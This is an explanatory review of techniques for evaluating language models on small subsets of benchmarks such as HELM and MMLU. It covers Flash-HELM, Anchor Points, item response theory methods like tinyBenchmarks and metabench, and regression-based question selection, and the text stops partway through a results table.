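Where the sampling formulas don't apply, researchers have to measure a subset's error, and most do it by replaying old results. They start with a record of many models' answers to every question in a benchmark, rank the models on only a few of those questions, and compare that ranking with the full one. They repeat this with hundreds of other subsets. A replay costs almost nothing because nobody has to run a model again. Replays are also useful for random subsets when a leaderboard combines many tests into one ranking, because the simple formulas don't cover that case.

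### Cutting questions, tests and prompts

Perlitz and colleagues reanalyzed the results of 37 models on HELM to check the benchmark's reliability. Liang and colleagues had written that they lacked uniform evidence for it. HELM's core has 16 tests with about 65,000 questions. Some tests combine several datasets, for a total of 40. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the 16 tests.

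To find out how much the choice of tests mattered, Perlitz and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 16 tests, with replacement, so some tests appeared more than once in a set and others not at all. They ranked the models on each set and used Kendall's tau to measure agreement with the original ranking. Their reliability measure, Decision Impact on Reliability, is the lower end of the 95% interval for that agreement. They also recorded how often the top two models swapped places and how much the win rates changed. They then repeated the experiment with datasets and with single questions.

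Redrawing the questions hardly changed the overall ranking, but redrawing the tests changed it a great deal. Another equally reasonable set of 16 tests could easily have produced a different order and a different winner. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise against dropping whole tests to save money, although benchmark designers often do.

A rough calculation shows why cutting questions from every test does less harm than cutting whole tests. Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points, and on a quarter of the questions exactly one of the models is right. On a benchmark with 16 tests of 1,000 questions each, keeping 100 questions from every test estimates the average gap with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Keeping two whole tests uses more questions (2,000 instead of 1,600), but the standard error is about 3.3 points,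 because the result is precise for those two tests and includes no information about the other 14.

HELM's ranking was nearly the same with a tenth of the questions as with all of them. However, neighbouring models often swapped places, even when the replay used as many questions as the full benchmark. Among the leading models, those two places apart swapped less than 5% of the time with a quarter of the questions, and those at least four places apart swapped that rarely with only a hundredth. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that it was pointless to discuss which model was best on HELM, however many of its questions an evaluator ran.

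They also found that HELM wastes computing by asking each question three times with different worked examples. Scores were more reliable when the same number of runs covered three times as many questions, each with one randomly chosen set of examples. HELM could cut over half of its computing with no loss of reliability.

Another problem is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model wins two of the three tests and ranks first. If a weaker model with scores of 9, 9 and 9 is added, the first model beats it on all three tests but the second beats it on only two, so the first two models tie. This happened on HELM, where OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model changed places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was included. The results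 of a replay that ranks by win rate therefore apply only to the set of models it used.

### Flash-HELM

Perlitz and colleagues used these results to design Flash-HELM, a procedure that asks weak models few questions and strong models many. They reasoned that users care whether a model is first or third but not whether it is 28th or 31st. *Efficient Benchmarking*, a guide from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs HELM, lists the margin of error in a model's rank, as a 95% interval, for each number of questions. The last column shows the ranks for which each margin is good enough under Flash-HELM.

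| Questions per test | Margin in rank | Computing saved | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5 | 400-fold | not used |
| 20 | ±4 | 200-fold | 20th and below |
| 50 | ±3 | 80-fold | 10th to 19th |
| 200 | ±2 | 20-fold | 5th to 9th |
| 1,000 | ±1 | 4-fold | 2nd to 4th |
| All | ±1 | none | 1st |

A new model first answers 20 questions from each of the 16 tests, or 320 in all. The software uses the answers to rank it among the models already on the leaderboard. If the model falls in the bottom group, the evaluation stops. Otherwise the model goes on to 50 questions per test, and the software checks whether it belongs between 10th and 19th place. The rounds continue this way, and only a candidate for first place runs the full benchmark.

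The published stopping rule adds the margin of error to a model's estimated rank and stops testing if the total reaches the group's boundary. If the rule is taken literally, testing would stop after the first round for a model estimated at 16th place, since 16 + 4 = 20, even though the model might really be 12th. Subtracting the margin from the estimated rank would be safer.

The often-quoted reduction of 100 to 200 times therefore preserves a model's rank to within three or four places either way. At 200 times, a model measured at 25th probably belongs between 21st and 29th. Hugging Face writes that such reductions preserved "nearly the same ordering", which is true of the ranking as a whole. If a margin of ±4 means that each model's rank has a standard error of two, about 31 of the 666 pairs among 37 models would be in the wrong order, for a tau of about 0.91, but the errors would include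 more than a third of the pairs of neighbouring models.

Stanford CRFM calls the margins very conservative and reports that no model in its experiments moved by more than two places. Perlitz and colleagues also tried Flash-HELM on seven models that HELM added after their main analysis, and the ranks were very close to those from full runs. Seven models are too few to show how often larger errors occur.

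The average saving is much smaller than 200-fold. If 37 models end up in the places the table assigns them, and each round reuses the answers from earlier rounds, they answer about 143,000 questions in total instead of 2.4 million, a saving of about 17-fold. Nearly half of those 143,000 questions go to the model in first place. A company releasing a new flagship model would save even less than the average, because such a model usually enters near the top.

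The guide works only with version 0.3.0 of HELM Classic, whose old results it downloads for comparison. The whole HELM project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### One question standing in for others

Flash-HELM draws its questions at random. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) tried to do better by choosing them. They noticed that models that are confident on one question, meaning they give a high probability to the right answer, are often confident on certain others too, so asking all of these questions is partly redundant.

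The method starts with at least ten source models that have answered the whole benchmark. It converts each model's confidence on each question, a probability *p*, to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. It then calculates the correlation between the source models' converted values for every pair of questions. A clustering algorithm picks a fixed number of questions, called anchor points, so that the other questions correlate as strongly as possible with their nearest anchor. Each anchor represents the group of questions closest to it. A new model answers only the anchors, and its score is its average confidence on them, weighted by group size.

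The invented example below shows each model's confidence in the right answer, in percent. Models A, B and C are the source models, and D is new.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Average of all six | Estimate from Q2 and Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 30 | 25 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 80 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
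| D | 80 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 45 | 30 | 60.8 | 65.0 |

Of the source models, A is the most confident on the first four questions and C the least. On the last two, B is the most confident and A the least. The questions therefore form one group of four and one group of two, with Q2 and Q5 as anchors. The estimate for D is (4 × 75 + 2 × 45) / 6, or 65.0. All four estimates are a few points too high, but they rank the models correctly. Without weighting by group size, B would come first with an average of 70 and A would drop to third with 57.5.

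Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from GLUE, an older collection that includes judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. They had 87 sets of answers, 27 from BERT-type models they had trained on each task and 60 from 20 other models, such as GPT-2 and text-davinci-003, with three prompts each. In each of 100 repetitions, they chose ten of the 87 at random as source models and ranked the other 77 using between 1 and 30 questions.

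Averaged over those subset sizes and the six tasks, Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random questions. If there are no ties, (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs are in the right order, so anchor points ordered about 81% of pairs correctly and random questions about 76%. Anchor points had the largest advantage in tiny subsets. Three anchor points from the film-review task ranked two models correctly 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random questions. Hugging Face's summary stated that 1 to 30 questions could rank 87 models and prompts, but didn't mention that anchor points put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

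Clustering questions by their wording instead of by models' answers worked much worse, with an average tau of 0.33 when the team used a general-purpose language encoder. Questions with similar wording are not always hard for the same models. In a sample from MMLU, for example, high-school and college physics questions shared much of their vocabulary but often had dissimilar patterns of model confidence.

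Vivek and colleagues ran only a small trial on MMLU, using seven models as sources and seven to rank, and tested six subjects separately. The average tau was 0.45 for anchor points and 0.38 for random questions. Anchor points did worse than random questions on global facts, a subject full of obscure statistics, where seven source models were probably too few to show which questions go together. These results are weak evidence of how well a short version of the whole benchmark would rank models, because each ranking covered only one subject.

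Random questions also catch up with anchors as the subset grows. Vivek and colleagues compared the two methods in 30 combinations of task and model family. In 19 of them, random questions had matched anchors by the time the subset reached 100 questions, and in five of those they did better. One reason is that the anchor score estimates average confidence while the full ranking uses accuracy, so the two rankings would not agree perfectly even if the subset included every question. Anchors are therefore most useful when an evaluator can run only a few dozen questions, but a subset that small has too much error to separate models with similar scores.

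The method also needs token probabilities, which Mai and Liang could not get from many commercial models, and it fails when a new model doesn't share the source models' pattern. One variant predicts a model's answer to each question. With 30 anchors, it predicted only 54% of the answers OpenAI's text-curie-001 gave on a yes-or-no task, barely better than chance. Choosing source models from several families reduced this risk, but Vivek and colleagues had no theory for choosing them. Later studies have tested the method on larger benchmarks and on models with similar scores.

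### Shortening by subject

A simpler way to choose questions is stratified sampling, which draws a set number at random from every subject. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) took 25 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, or 350 of its 12,032 questions. With equal numbers per subject, the average score on the sample estimates the macro average, and estimating the micro average requires weighting the subjects by size. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error with 350 questions is about 2.1 points.

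Stratifying removes only the error from drawing too many questions from easy or hard subjects, which is usually a small part of the total. Suppose a model scores 88% and its accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 8 points. The variance of its score on a single question is 0.1056, and differences between subjects account for 0.0064 of that, or 6%. Stratifying would then cut the standard error by 3%. The main benefit of stratifying is that the sample includes every subject.

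Many researchers shorten tests by leaving out subjects. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) used 30 of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen at random. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) used ten subjects chosen for their relevance to professional advice, with 30 questions from each, and warned that these were too few for precise results on single subjects. Checks against the full test are less common. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) included one, drawing 30 random samples of MMLU-Pro with 200 questions per subject. Results on these samples had an average correlation of 0.919 with those on the full set.

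Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, argued for using a subset of five MMLU subjects. In the study, a model answers a question, reads an argument against its answer, and gives a revised answer, which is checked for correctness. In one experiment, a second model wrote the opposing argument. With 14 models there are 182 pairings, and running each on all of MMLU would have meant asking more than 2.5 million questions. Abbasloo kept US foreign policy, management, computer security, public relations and business ethics, which have just over 500 questions in total, and called them a reliable proxy for the full benchmark.

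All 13 models compared had lower ordinary accuracy on the five subjects than on all 57, by between 0.2 and 4.0 points and by 2.1 on average. A random sample of the same size would have had an average error of about 1.2 points, so the five subjects were worse than a random sample for estimating scores.

The five subjects did better at ranking, because most of the error was common to all the models. Of the 77 pairs with different full scores, 72 kept their order, for a tau of 0.87. Most of the swaps were between models less than a point apart, but GPT-5-chat led GPT-4o by 1.7 points on the full benchmark and trailed it by 0.6 on the five subjects. Once the shared drop is removed, about one point of error per model remains, roughly what a random sample would give. The defence is therefore fair for ranking these models by ordinary accuracy.

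It is weaker for other models. None of the five subjects is mathematics or natural science. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analysed 4,272 models' answers to MMLU and found that accuracy dropped considerably in mathematical subjects. Leaving those subjects out would probably raise a weak model's score. GPT-3, for example, did far better in US foreign policy than on MMLU as a whole. All of Abbasloo's 13 models, however, scored lower on the five subjects. Comparing old and new models on those five could thus understate how much the new ones have improved.

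Abbasloo also used the subset to measure how models respond to opposing arguments and found that this depends strongly on the topic. Llama 3.3 70B held up well in elementary mathematics and badly in moral disputes. Agreement on ordinary accuracy gives little reason to expect the five subjects to represent the other 52 in this kind of experiment. Testing ten random questions from each of the 57 subjects would have cost about the same.

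### Limits of replayed answers

Every replay uses models that already exist. This matters less for a random subset than for anchor points, because a random draw doesn't depend on any model's earlier answers. But Flash-HELM's margins come from models released in 2023 or earlier. If models on a newer leaderboard have closer scores, the same error will move them by more places.

The usual way of dividing models into sources and targets can also make a method look better than it is. Vivek and colleagues split their 87 sets of answers at random, so the same model could be a source with one prompt and a target with another, and models from the same family could fall on both sides. An evaluator testing a new kind of model has no similar models to use as sources. In a harder test, the team used free models as sources and OpenAI's as targets, and the average tau was 0.57 for anchors and 0.50 for random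 questions.

The recorded answers also come from one protocol, so a replay cannot show whether the same questions would work equally well with another answer format. A replay treats the full ranking as correct, but the order of neighbouring models on HELM was partly due to chance. A subset that matched that order exactly would have reproduced the part due to chance too.

High correlations are also easy to get when the models differ widely. Suppose a subset adds an independent error of about three points to each model's score. If the models' full scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between subset scores and full scores is 15/√(15² + 3²), or 0.98. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.55, although the subset is equally accurate in both cases. A figure like the 0.919 for MMLU-Pro therefore means little without the spread of the models' scores.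 HELM's models ranged from 350 million parameters to well over 100 billion, and a few hundred questions are enough to tell most of those apart.

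## Experiments with models of question difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for which questions a test taker gets right as well as how many. NAEP, the national assessment of school students in the United States, gives different students different blocks of questions. A student who scores 60% on a hard block may know more than one who scores 70% on an easy block. IRT uses all the students' answers to estimate how hard each question is, then puts every student on one scale based on those estimates.

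An evaluator has the same problem when a new model has answered 100 MMLU questions and older models have answered all 14,042. But the evaluator has a harder goal, a reliable score for every model. NAEP only reports results for groups, so it gives each student too few questions for a reliable individual score.

### Ability and difficulty

IRT gives each test taker an ability, *t*, and each question two parameters, *a* and *b*. In one common version, the chance of a right answer is

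P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·t + b))

where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The parameter a, often called the discrimination, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. A higher b lowers the chance for every test taker. The chance is 50% when a·t equals b, so with a single ability the halfway point is at t = b/a. The table works this out for two invented questions.

| Ability t | Question 1 (a = 1, b = 0) | Question 2 (a = 3, b = 3) |
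|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |

Question 2 is harder for most test takers, and it separates those with abilities of 0 and 2 much more sharply. If b rises from 0 to 3 in question 1 and a stays at 1, the chance of a correct answer at an ability of 0 falls from 50% to 5%, and the ability needed for a 50% chance rises from 0 to 3.

Software estimates a, b and t from a table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that best fit the table. Once a and b are fixed for each question, the estimate of a new model's ability is the t that makes its answers most probable. If a model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, its estimated t is about 0.38. The formula can then predict the model's result on a question it never answered. On a third question with a = 2 and b = 0, the model's chance of being right would be 68%, so its expected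 score on all three questions is (1 + 0 + 0.68)/3, or 56%.

Ability can also be a list of numbers, one for each kind of skill. Then a is a list too, and a·t is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in the first skill and −1 in the second, and b is 0. The model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a = (2, 0), which needs only the first skill, and a 12% chance with a = (0, 2), which needs only the second.

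The formula lets the chance of a correct answer fall to zero, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, NAEP's *Item Scaling Models* uses a version with a third parameter that sets a minimum for this chance.

### From 100 answers to a full score

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used the two-parameter version to choose a subset and to estimate the full score from it. They fitted the IRT model to the source models' answers, trying abilities with 2, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and choosing the number that best predicted answers they had set aside. The fitted model gave each question its a values and its b. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values, and kept the question nearest the centre of each group.

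The simplest estimate weights each of the 100 questions by the share of the benchmark that its group represents, as in the Anchor Points method. For MMLU, the team adjusted the weights so that all 57 subjects counted equally, which makes the macro average the target.

The second estimate, called p-IRT (performance-IRT), works like the three-question example above. The software estimates the new model's ability from its answers, predicts its chance of answering each remaining question correctly, and averages the real answers with the predictions. On MMLU, the 100 real answers make up 0.7% of that average, so p-IRT will be wrong if the IRT formula describes a model badly, and asking a few hundred more questions may not help much.

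The weighted sample has the opposite problem, since it depends little on the formula but has a large chance error. Maia Polo's team blended the two estimates and called the result gp-IRT (generalized p-IRT):

estimate = w × weighted sample + (1 − w) × p-IRT

w = bias² / (bias² + variance/n)

Here n is the number of questions in the subset, and the variance is calculated from the source models' right and wrong answers. The team divided this variance by 4 because they assumed that well-chosen questions give half the standard error of random ones. To estimate the bias, they fitted IRT to some of the source models and measured its average error on the others.

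Suppose the bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 4 and then by 100 questions gives 0.0005, and the squared bias is 0.0004, so w is 0.0004/0.0009, or about 0.44. If the weighted sample gives 66% and p-IRT gives 62%, the blend is 0.44 × 66 + 0.56 × 62, or about 63.8%. With 400 questions, w would rise to 0.76, because a larger sample has less chance error.

If the assumptions hold, the typical error of this blend is 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the sample and 2.0 for p-IRT. But the factor of 4 is a default rather than a measurement. The bias figure also includes some chance error, so it probably overstates the consistent bias and gives the sample too much weight.

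### Results on the leaderboard's models

For the main experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues downloaded the answers of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024. They used three quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets. They split the models at random in one version and used the newest models as targets in the other, which is closer to how an evaluator would use the method.

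With 100 questions per test, the average error was about two points in both versions. This reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an average error of 1.9 points on models released between 30 December and 18 January. In the random split, the error stayed within four points for all but one of the 99 target models, which had an extremely low score. For the leaderboard's overall average, 30 questions from each of the six tests were enough, reducing the total from 29,000 questions to 180.

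According to sampling theory, 100 random questions would give an average error of 3.8 points for a model with 65% accuracy, and it would take about 400 to reduce that to 1.9. In the team's own comparison, random sampling also needed more than 400 MMLU questions to match their method with 100. IRT therefore needed about a quarter as many questions as random sampling, and most of the 140-fold cut came from accepting an error of two points.

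In the documentation for their software, Maia Polo and colleagues list the average error, in points, for the 100-question subsets they released.

| Test | Weighted sample | p-IRT | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The blend is the safest choice, although it does slightly worse than the plain sample on HellaSwag. All the figures are probably a little optimistic because the target models were not a fully independent check. The team built five versions of each subset and released the one whose weighted sample did best on those models. This way of selecting subsets also favours the first column.

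Scores are harder to estimate for models trained for a specialty. A model built for biology may get hard biology questions right and easy history questions wrong, which few source models do. The team collected 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance and estimated their MMLU scores. The error rose only slightly with questions chosen by IRT, but it rose more when the team had clustered questions directly by which source models got them right. The second method gave a few questions very large weights, so one unexpected answer could shift the estimate substantially.

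An appendix repeats the comparisons with rank correlation, and the team concludes that tiny samples can rank models efficiently. Ranking was easier because the models came from across the leaderboard, excluding only those that scored below 30% on MMLU. A high correlation is therefore little evidence that the samples can correctly order two models a point apart.

The method may also save developers money when they compare prompts. The team fitted IRT to the results of eight LLaMA models on 750 questions with 15 instruction templates, and reported that a few answers were enough to predict how well a model would do with a new template.

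Maia Polo and colleagues recommend periodically choosing new questions and refitting the parameters with data from newer models. They expect larger errors if models improve quickly, or if a new architecture or new training data leads models to fail easy questions and answer hard ones. The targets in the by-date split were only about three weeks newer than the sources, though results were similar in a second test with three months of newer models. The released parameters date from January 2024 and are based on models far weaker than today's. The documentation also warns that newer versions of the Evaluation Harness can give scores that differ from the leaderboard's.

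### metabench

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) doubted that 395 models were enough to fit such a complicated version of IRT. With 15 abilities, each question has 16 parameters, and about 296 source models answered it, which gives fewer than 19 answers per parameter. The predictions can be accurate even if the fit is poor, and they were accurate for Maia Polo's target models, but a poor fit makes the parameters unreliable as descriptions of the questions.

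Kipnis and colleagues used one ability per test and far more data. They collected 152 million answers from 6,875 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 5,055 of which had run all six tests. They then cut the tests in stages:

1. They removed questions that more than 95% of models got right, and questions whose answers had almost no relation to the total score. HellaSwag lost 43% of its questions this way and MMLU lost 11%.
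2. They drew 10,000 random subsets of 350 questions from each test and kept the one that best predicted the full score.
3. They fitted IRT to those 350 questions and calculated how informative each one was at each level of ability.
4. They divided the range of abilities into bands and took the most informative question in each band.

The measure in the third stage is Fisher information, which for the two-parameter formula is a² × P × (1 − P). It is largest when a is high and the model has an even chance of answering correctly. In the table of two invented questions, question 2 has an information of 2.25 for a model with an ability of 1, and question 1 has 0.20. For a model with an ability of −1, question 2 has 0.02 and question 1, the easier one, still has 0.20, so question 1 is more useful. The most informative MMLU question in one band of ability asks what family most European languages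 belong to, and in another band it is about the stone blades and bone tools of two prehistoric traditions.

The finished test has 858 questions, 3% of the original number. The software estimates a model's full score from its estimated ability and its raw score on the subset, using curves fitted to the source models. The next table gives the average absolute error, in points, for the tenth of the models that the team held out. The fourth column gives the error when the software estimates each full score from the answers to all six short tests.

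| Test | Questions kept | Error, own answers | Error, all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 145 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 96 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 133 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

For the average of the six scores, the error was 0.44 points and the rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.998. Kipnis and colleagues write that they halved the error of tinyBenchmarks, but for MMLU that holds only if the evaluator runs all 858 questions. With just the 96 MMLU questions, the expected error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the released tinyBenchmarks subset. The larger number of source models may explain the rest of the improvement.

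The random split also improved the results. Many models on the leaderboard were fine-tuned from the same few base models, so most of the held-out models probably had close relatives among the source models. Kipnis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but leave it to others to measure how much it inflates the results. They did not repeat the harder test in which the target models are newer than the source models.

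The team also checked which parts of the method matter. Adding a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for guessing, as NAEP does, made almost no difference. Choosing questions by information helped, but only modestly compared with the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size. On MMLU, the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.7 points for the chosen subset and 1.9 for the best random one. On GSM8K, the best random subset was slightly better. Choosing from clusters of questions with similar parameters raised the error on every test, by 26% on MMLU. That experiment used at most 30 clusters and drew several questions from each, so it doesn't show how tinyBenchmarks, which uses one weighted question per cluster, would have done.

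In the team's first-stage IRT results, the benchmark with the lower error also had the lower rank correlation. With 350 questions per test, the root mean square error was 1.0 points on MMLU and 1.4 on GSM8K, while the rank correlation was 0.967 on MMLU and 0.995 on GSM8K. This is probably because scores were much more widely spread on GSM8K.

A test of 858 questions is easier to memorize than one of 28,632, so Kipnis and colleagues built a second version from 751 other questions. They trained three small Llama models on the first version. Scores on that version rose by 6 to 8 points, while scores on the second rose by 0.4 to 3.3. A developer can therefore tune a model on one version and use the other as a partial check for memorization.

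Few benchmarks have results from thousands of models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that metabench tends to do worse than other methods with the few dozen source models they used. They add that IRT models take a lot of computing to fit and give unstable predictions, which makes rankings less accurate. A possible remedy is to get more information from each answer by using the option a model chose, since two models that miss the same question may choose different wrong options. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports that an IRT model of the chosen options gave useful question parameters with only five source models.

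### One factor behind six tests

In metabench, adding answers from the other five tests improved the estimate of each test's score, which suggests that the tests overlap. Kipnis and colleagues measured the overlap with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated ones. With one hidden factor, each test score is a multiple of the factor plus something specific to that test. A single factor accounted for 79.3% of the variance in the six full scores, and the same share of the variance in the abilities estimated from the short tests.

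Studies of other benchmarks have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten current benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider range of newer tests, including many for agents, and found that the largest component accounted for only about half.

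There is strong evidence for a dominant factor, but only weak evidence that it is the only one. Kipnis and colleagues preferred one factor for simplicity and called its fit decent, but their main measure of misfit (RMSEA) was about 0.3, and psychologists usually want it below 0.08. The estimated correlation between ARC and the factor was 1.001, another sign of poor fit, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. A two-factor model separated the abilities needed for MMLU and GSM8K from those needed for the other four tests, and explained eight percentage points more of the variance.

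Part of the common factor also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that early models do badly on everything and late ones do well on everything, so any two tests will rank them similarly. Epoch AI gives the same warning about the median rank correlation of 0.73 it found between benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance on four tests fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the 64% comes from four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would tend to put more than half of the variance on one component.

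A strong common factor makes running all six full tests wasteful for someone who only wants a general ranking of very different models, but it doesn't make the tests interchangeable. The factor's correlation with MMLU scores was 0.87, which leaves 24% of their variance unexplained. If those scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate based on the factor alone would typically be off by about five points, several times the error from asking 96 MMLU questions. The unexplained variance can also change the order of models with similar overall ability. This is consistent with the HELM replays, in which a different set of tests could easily produce a different winner.

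How far an evaluator can rely on the common factor also depends on why it exists. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or that developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller component, on which models score high if they are good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. If the second explanation is right, a developer with unusual priorities could produce a model whose scores don't follow the common factor, and a test that relied on the factor would estimate them badly.

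Developers often need the part of a score that the general ability factor leaves out. SmolLM2's two collections of web text would have looked nearly equal on a single measure of general ability, and the team would have had no reason to blend them.

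## Experiments with regression and adaptive question choice

IRT estimates a model's score using a theory of how ability and difficulty produce right answers. Regression, which needs no such theory, fits a formula that predicts the source models' full scores from their answers on the subset, then applies it to new models. Bowyer and colleagues argue that shortening a benchmark is an ordinary case of an old statistical problem, choosing which input variables to keep in a regression, with each question as a variable.

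### Informative questions that don't overlap

They choose questions with mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance), which uses mutual information. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A question's relevance is the mutual information between the source models' results on it and their full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the questions already in the subset. The software starts with the most relevant question, then keeps adding the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy.

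Suppose eight source models form four pairs, from the two best to the two worst. The best four models get questions 1 and 2 right, and only the best two get question 3 right. Questions 1 and 2 tie for relevance, and the software happens to pick question 1. The table compares questions 2 and 3.

| Question | Relevance (bits) | Redundancy with question 1 (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
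| 3 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 2.6 |

Question 2 would only repeat the information from question 1. Question 3 is less informative alone, but it separates the two best models from the next two, so the software adds it. The real calculation uses the models' exact scores instead of four levels.

A question that nearly every model gets right has little relevance, because its result is almost certain in advance. Relevance can be at most 1 bit if half of the source models answer correctly, and at most 0.47 bits if 90% do. Subsets chosen by mRMR therefore consist mostly of medium-difficulty questions, while anchor points and tinyBenchmarks choose questions that represent the benchmark's whole range.

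### From answers to a score

In its simplest form, the regression gives each question in the subset a weight and adds up the weights of the questions that a model gets right. The difficulty is that there are far more questions than source models. A 5% subset of MMLU-Pro has about 600 questions, and countless sets of 600 weights would fit the scores of 30 source models perfectly. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimize

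(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where a larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so that no single answer can move the estimate much. Kernel ridge regression, in the version that worked best here, also takes pairs of questions into account. Getting two particular questions right can then raise the estimate by more or less than the two separate effects. Including groups of three or four questions made the predictions worse, probably because the formula began to fit chance patterns.

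Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on up to 448 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and up to 83 from HELM. They used seven benchmarks for the leaderboard models, including MMLU-Pro, and six for the HELM models, including MMLU. Neither set included HellaSwag. They drew the source models from across the range of full scores and repeated the experiments with five random splits. With 30 source models and 5% subsets, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had the lowest error and the highest rank correlation. The next table gives averages over the seven leaderboard benchmarks for 10% subsets and 30 source models.

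| Choice of questions | Prediction | Average error (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | Kernel ridge | 1.54 | 0.835 |
| mRMR | Ridge | 1.79 | 0.823 |
| tinyBenchmarks | Blend of sample and IRT | 1.85 | 0.796 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel ridge | 1.86 | 0.800 |
| Random | Plain average | 2.80 | 0.770 |
| Anchor points | Weighted average | 3.77 | 0.744 |

A random sample would need about 27% of a benchmark's questions to match the error of the best method at 10%, according to the sampling formulas. The gain in ranking is smaller. A tau of 0.835 means about 8% of model pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 11.5% for random questions. These subsets are also much larger than those in tinyBenchmarks. A tenth of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200 questions, a 10-fold reduction, while tinyBenchmarks achieved a 140-fold reduction on MMLU.

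Ranking models may not require the regression. When Bowyer and colleagues ranked models by their plain average on the mRMR questions, tau was 0.825, compared with 0.822 for kernel ridge regression on the same questions. An average over medium-difficulty questions is a poor estimate of the full score, but it can still put the models in the right order. The regression mainly converts that average to the right scale.

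The method's main weakness is that it needs enough source models to identify the informative questions. Suppose 15 models answered the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by flipping coins. On about five questions, every model above some full score would be right and every model below it wrong, so those questions would look perfectly informative by chance. With 30 models, this would almost never happen. In the experiments with 15 source models, the tinyBenchmarks blend had a lower error than mRMR, but its rankings were less accurate.

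### Questions on which models disagree

An evaluator can also get more information from each answer by recording the probability that the model gives to every option. In *DISCO*, Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities both to choose questions and to predict scores. For each question, they take the highest probability that any source model gives to each option and add these up. If all the models are sure of option A, the total is close to 1. If one model gives A a probability of 0.9, another gives B 0.8 and a third gives C 0.9, the total is at least 2.6. They select the 100 questions with the highest totals and do not try to avoid overlap between them.

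Rubinstein and colleagues call the new model's probabilities on those questions its signature. Software compresses the signature into a shorter list of numbers, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the full score from that list. The method assumes that models with similar signatures have similar scores.

The team used 424 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the oldest 382 as source models and the other 42 as target models. The table gives the average error in points and Spearman's rho for tests of 100 questions. The tinyBenchmarks row shows the most accurate version the team tested.

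| Questions and prediction | MMLU error | MMLU rho | HellaSwag error | HellaSwag rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 3.45 | 0.916 | 2.85 | 0.839 |
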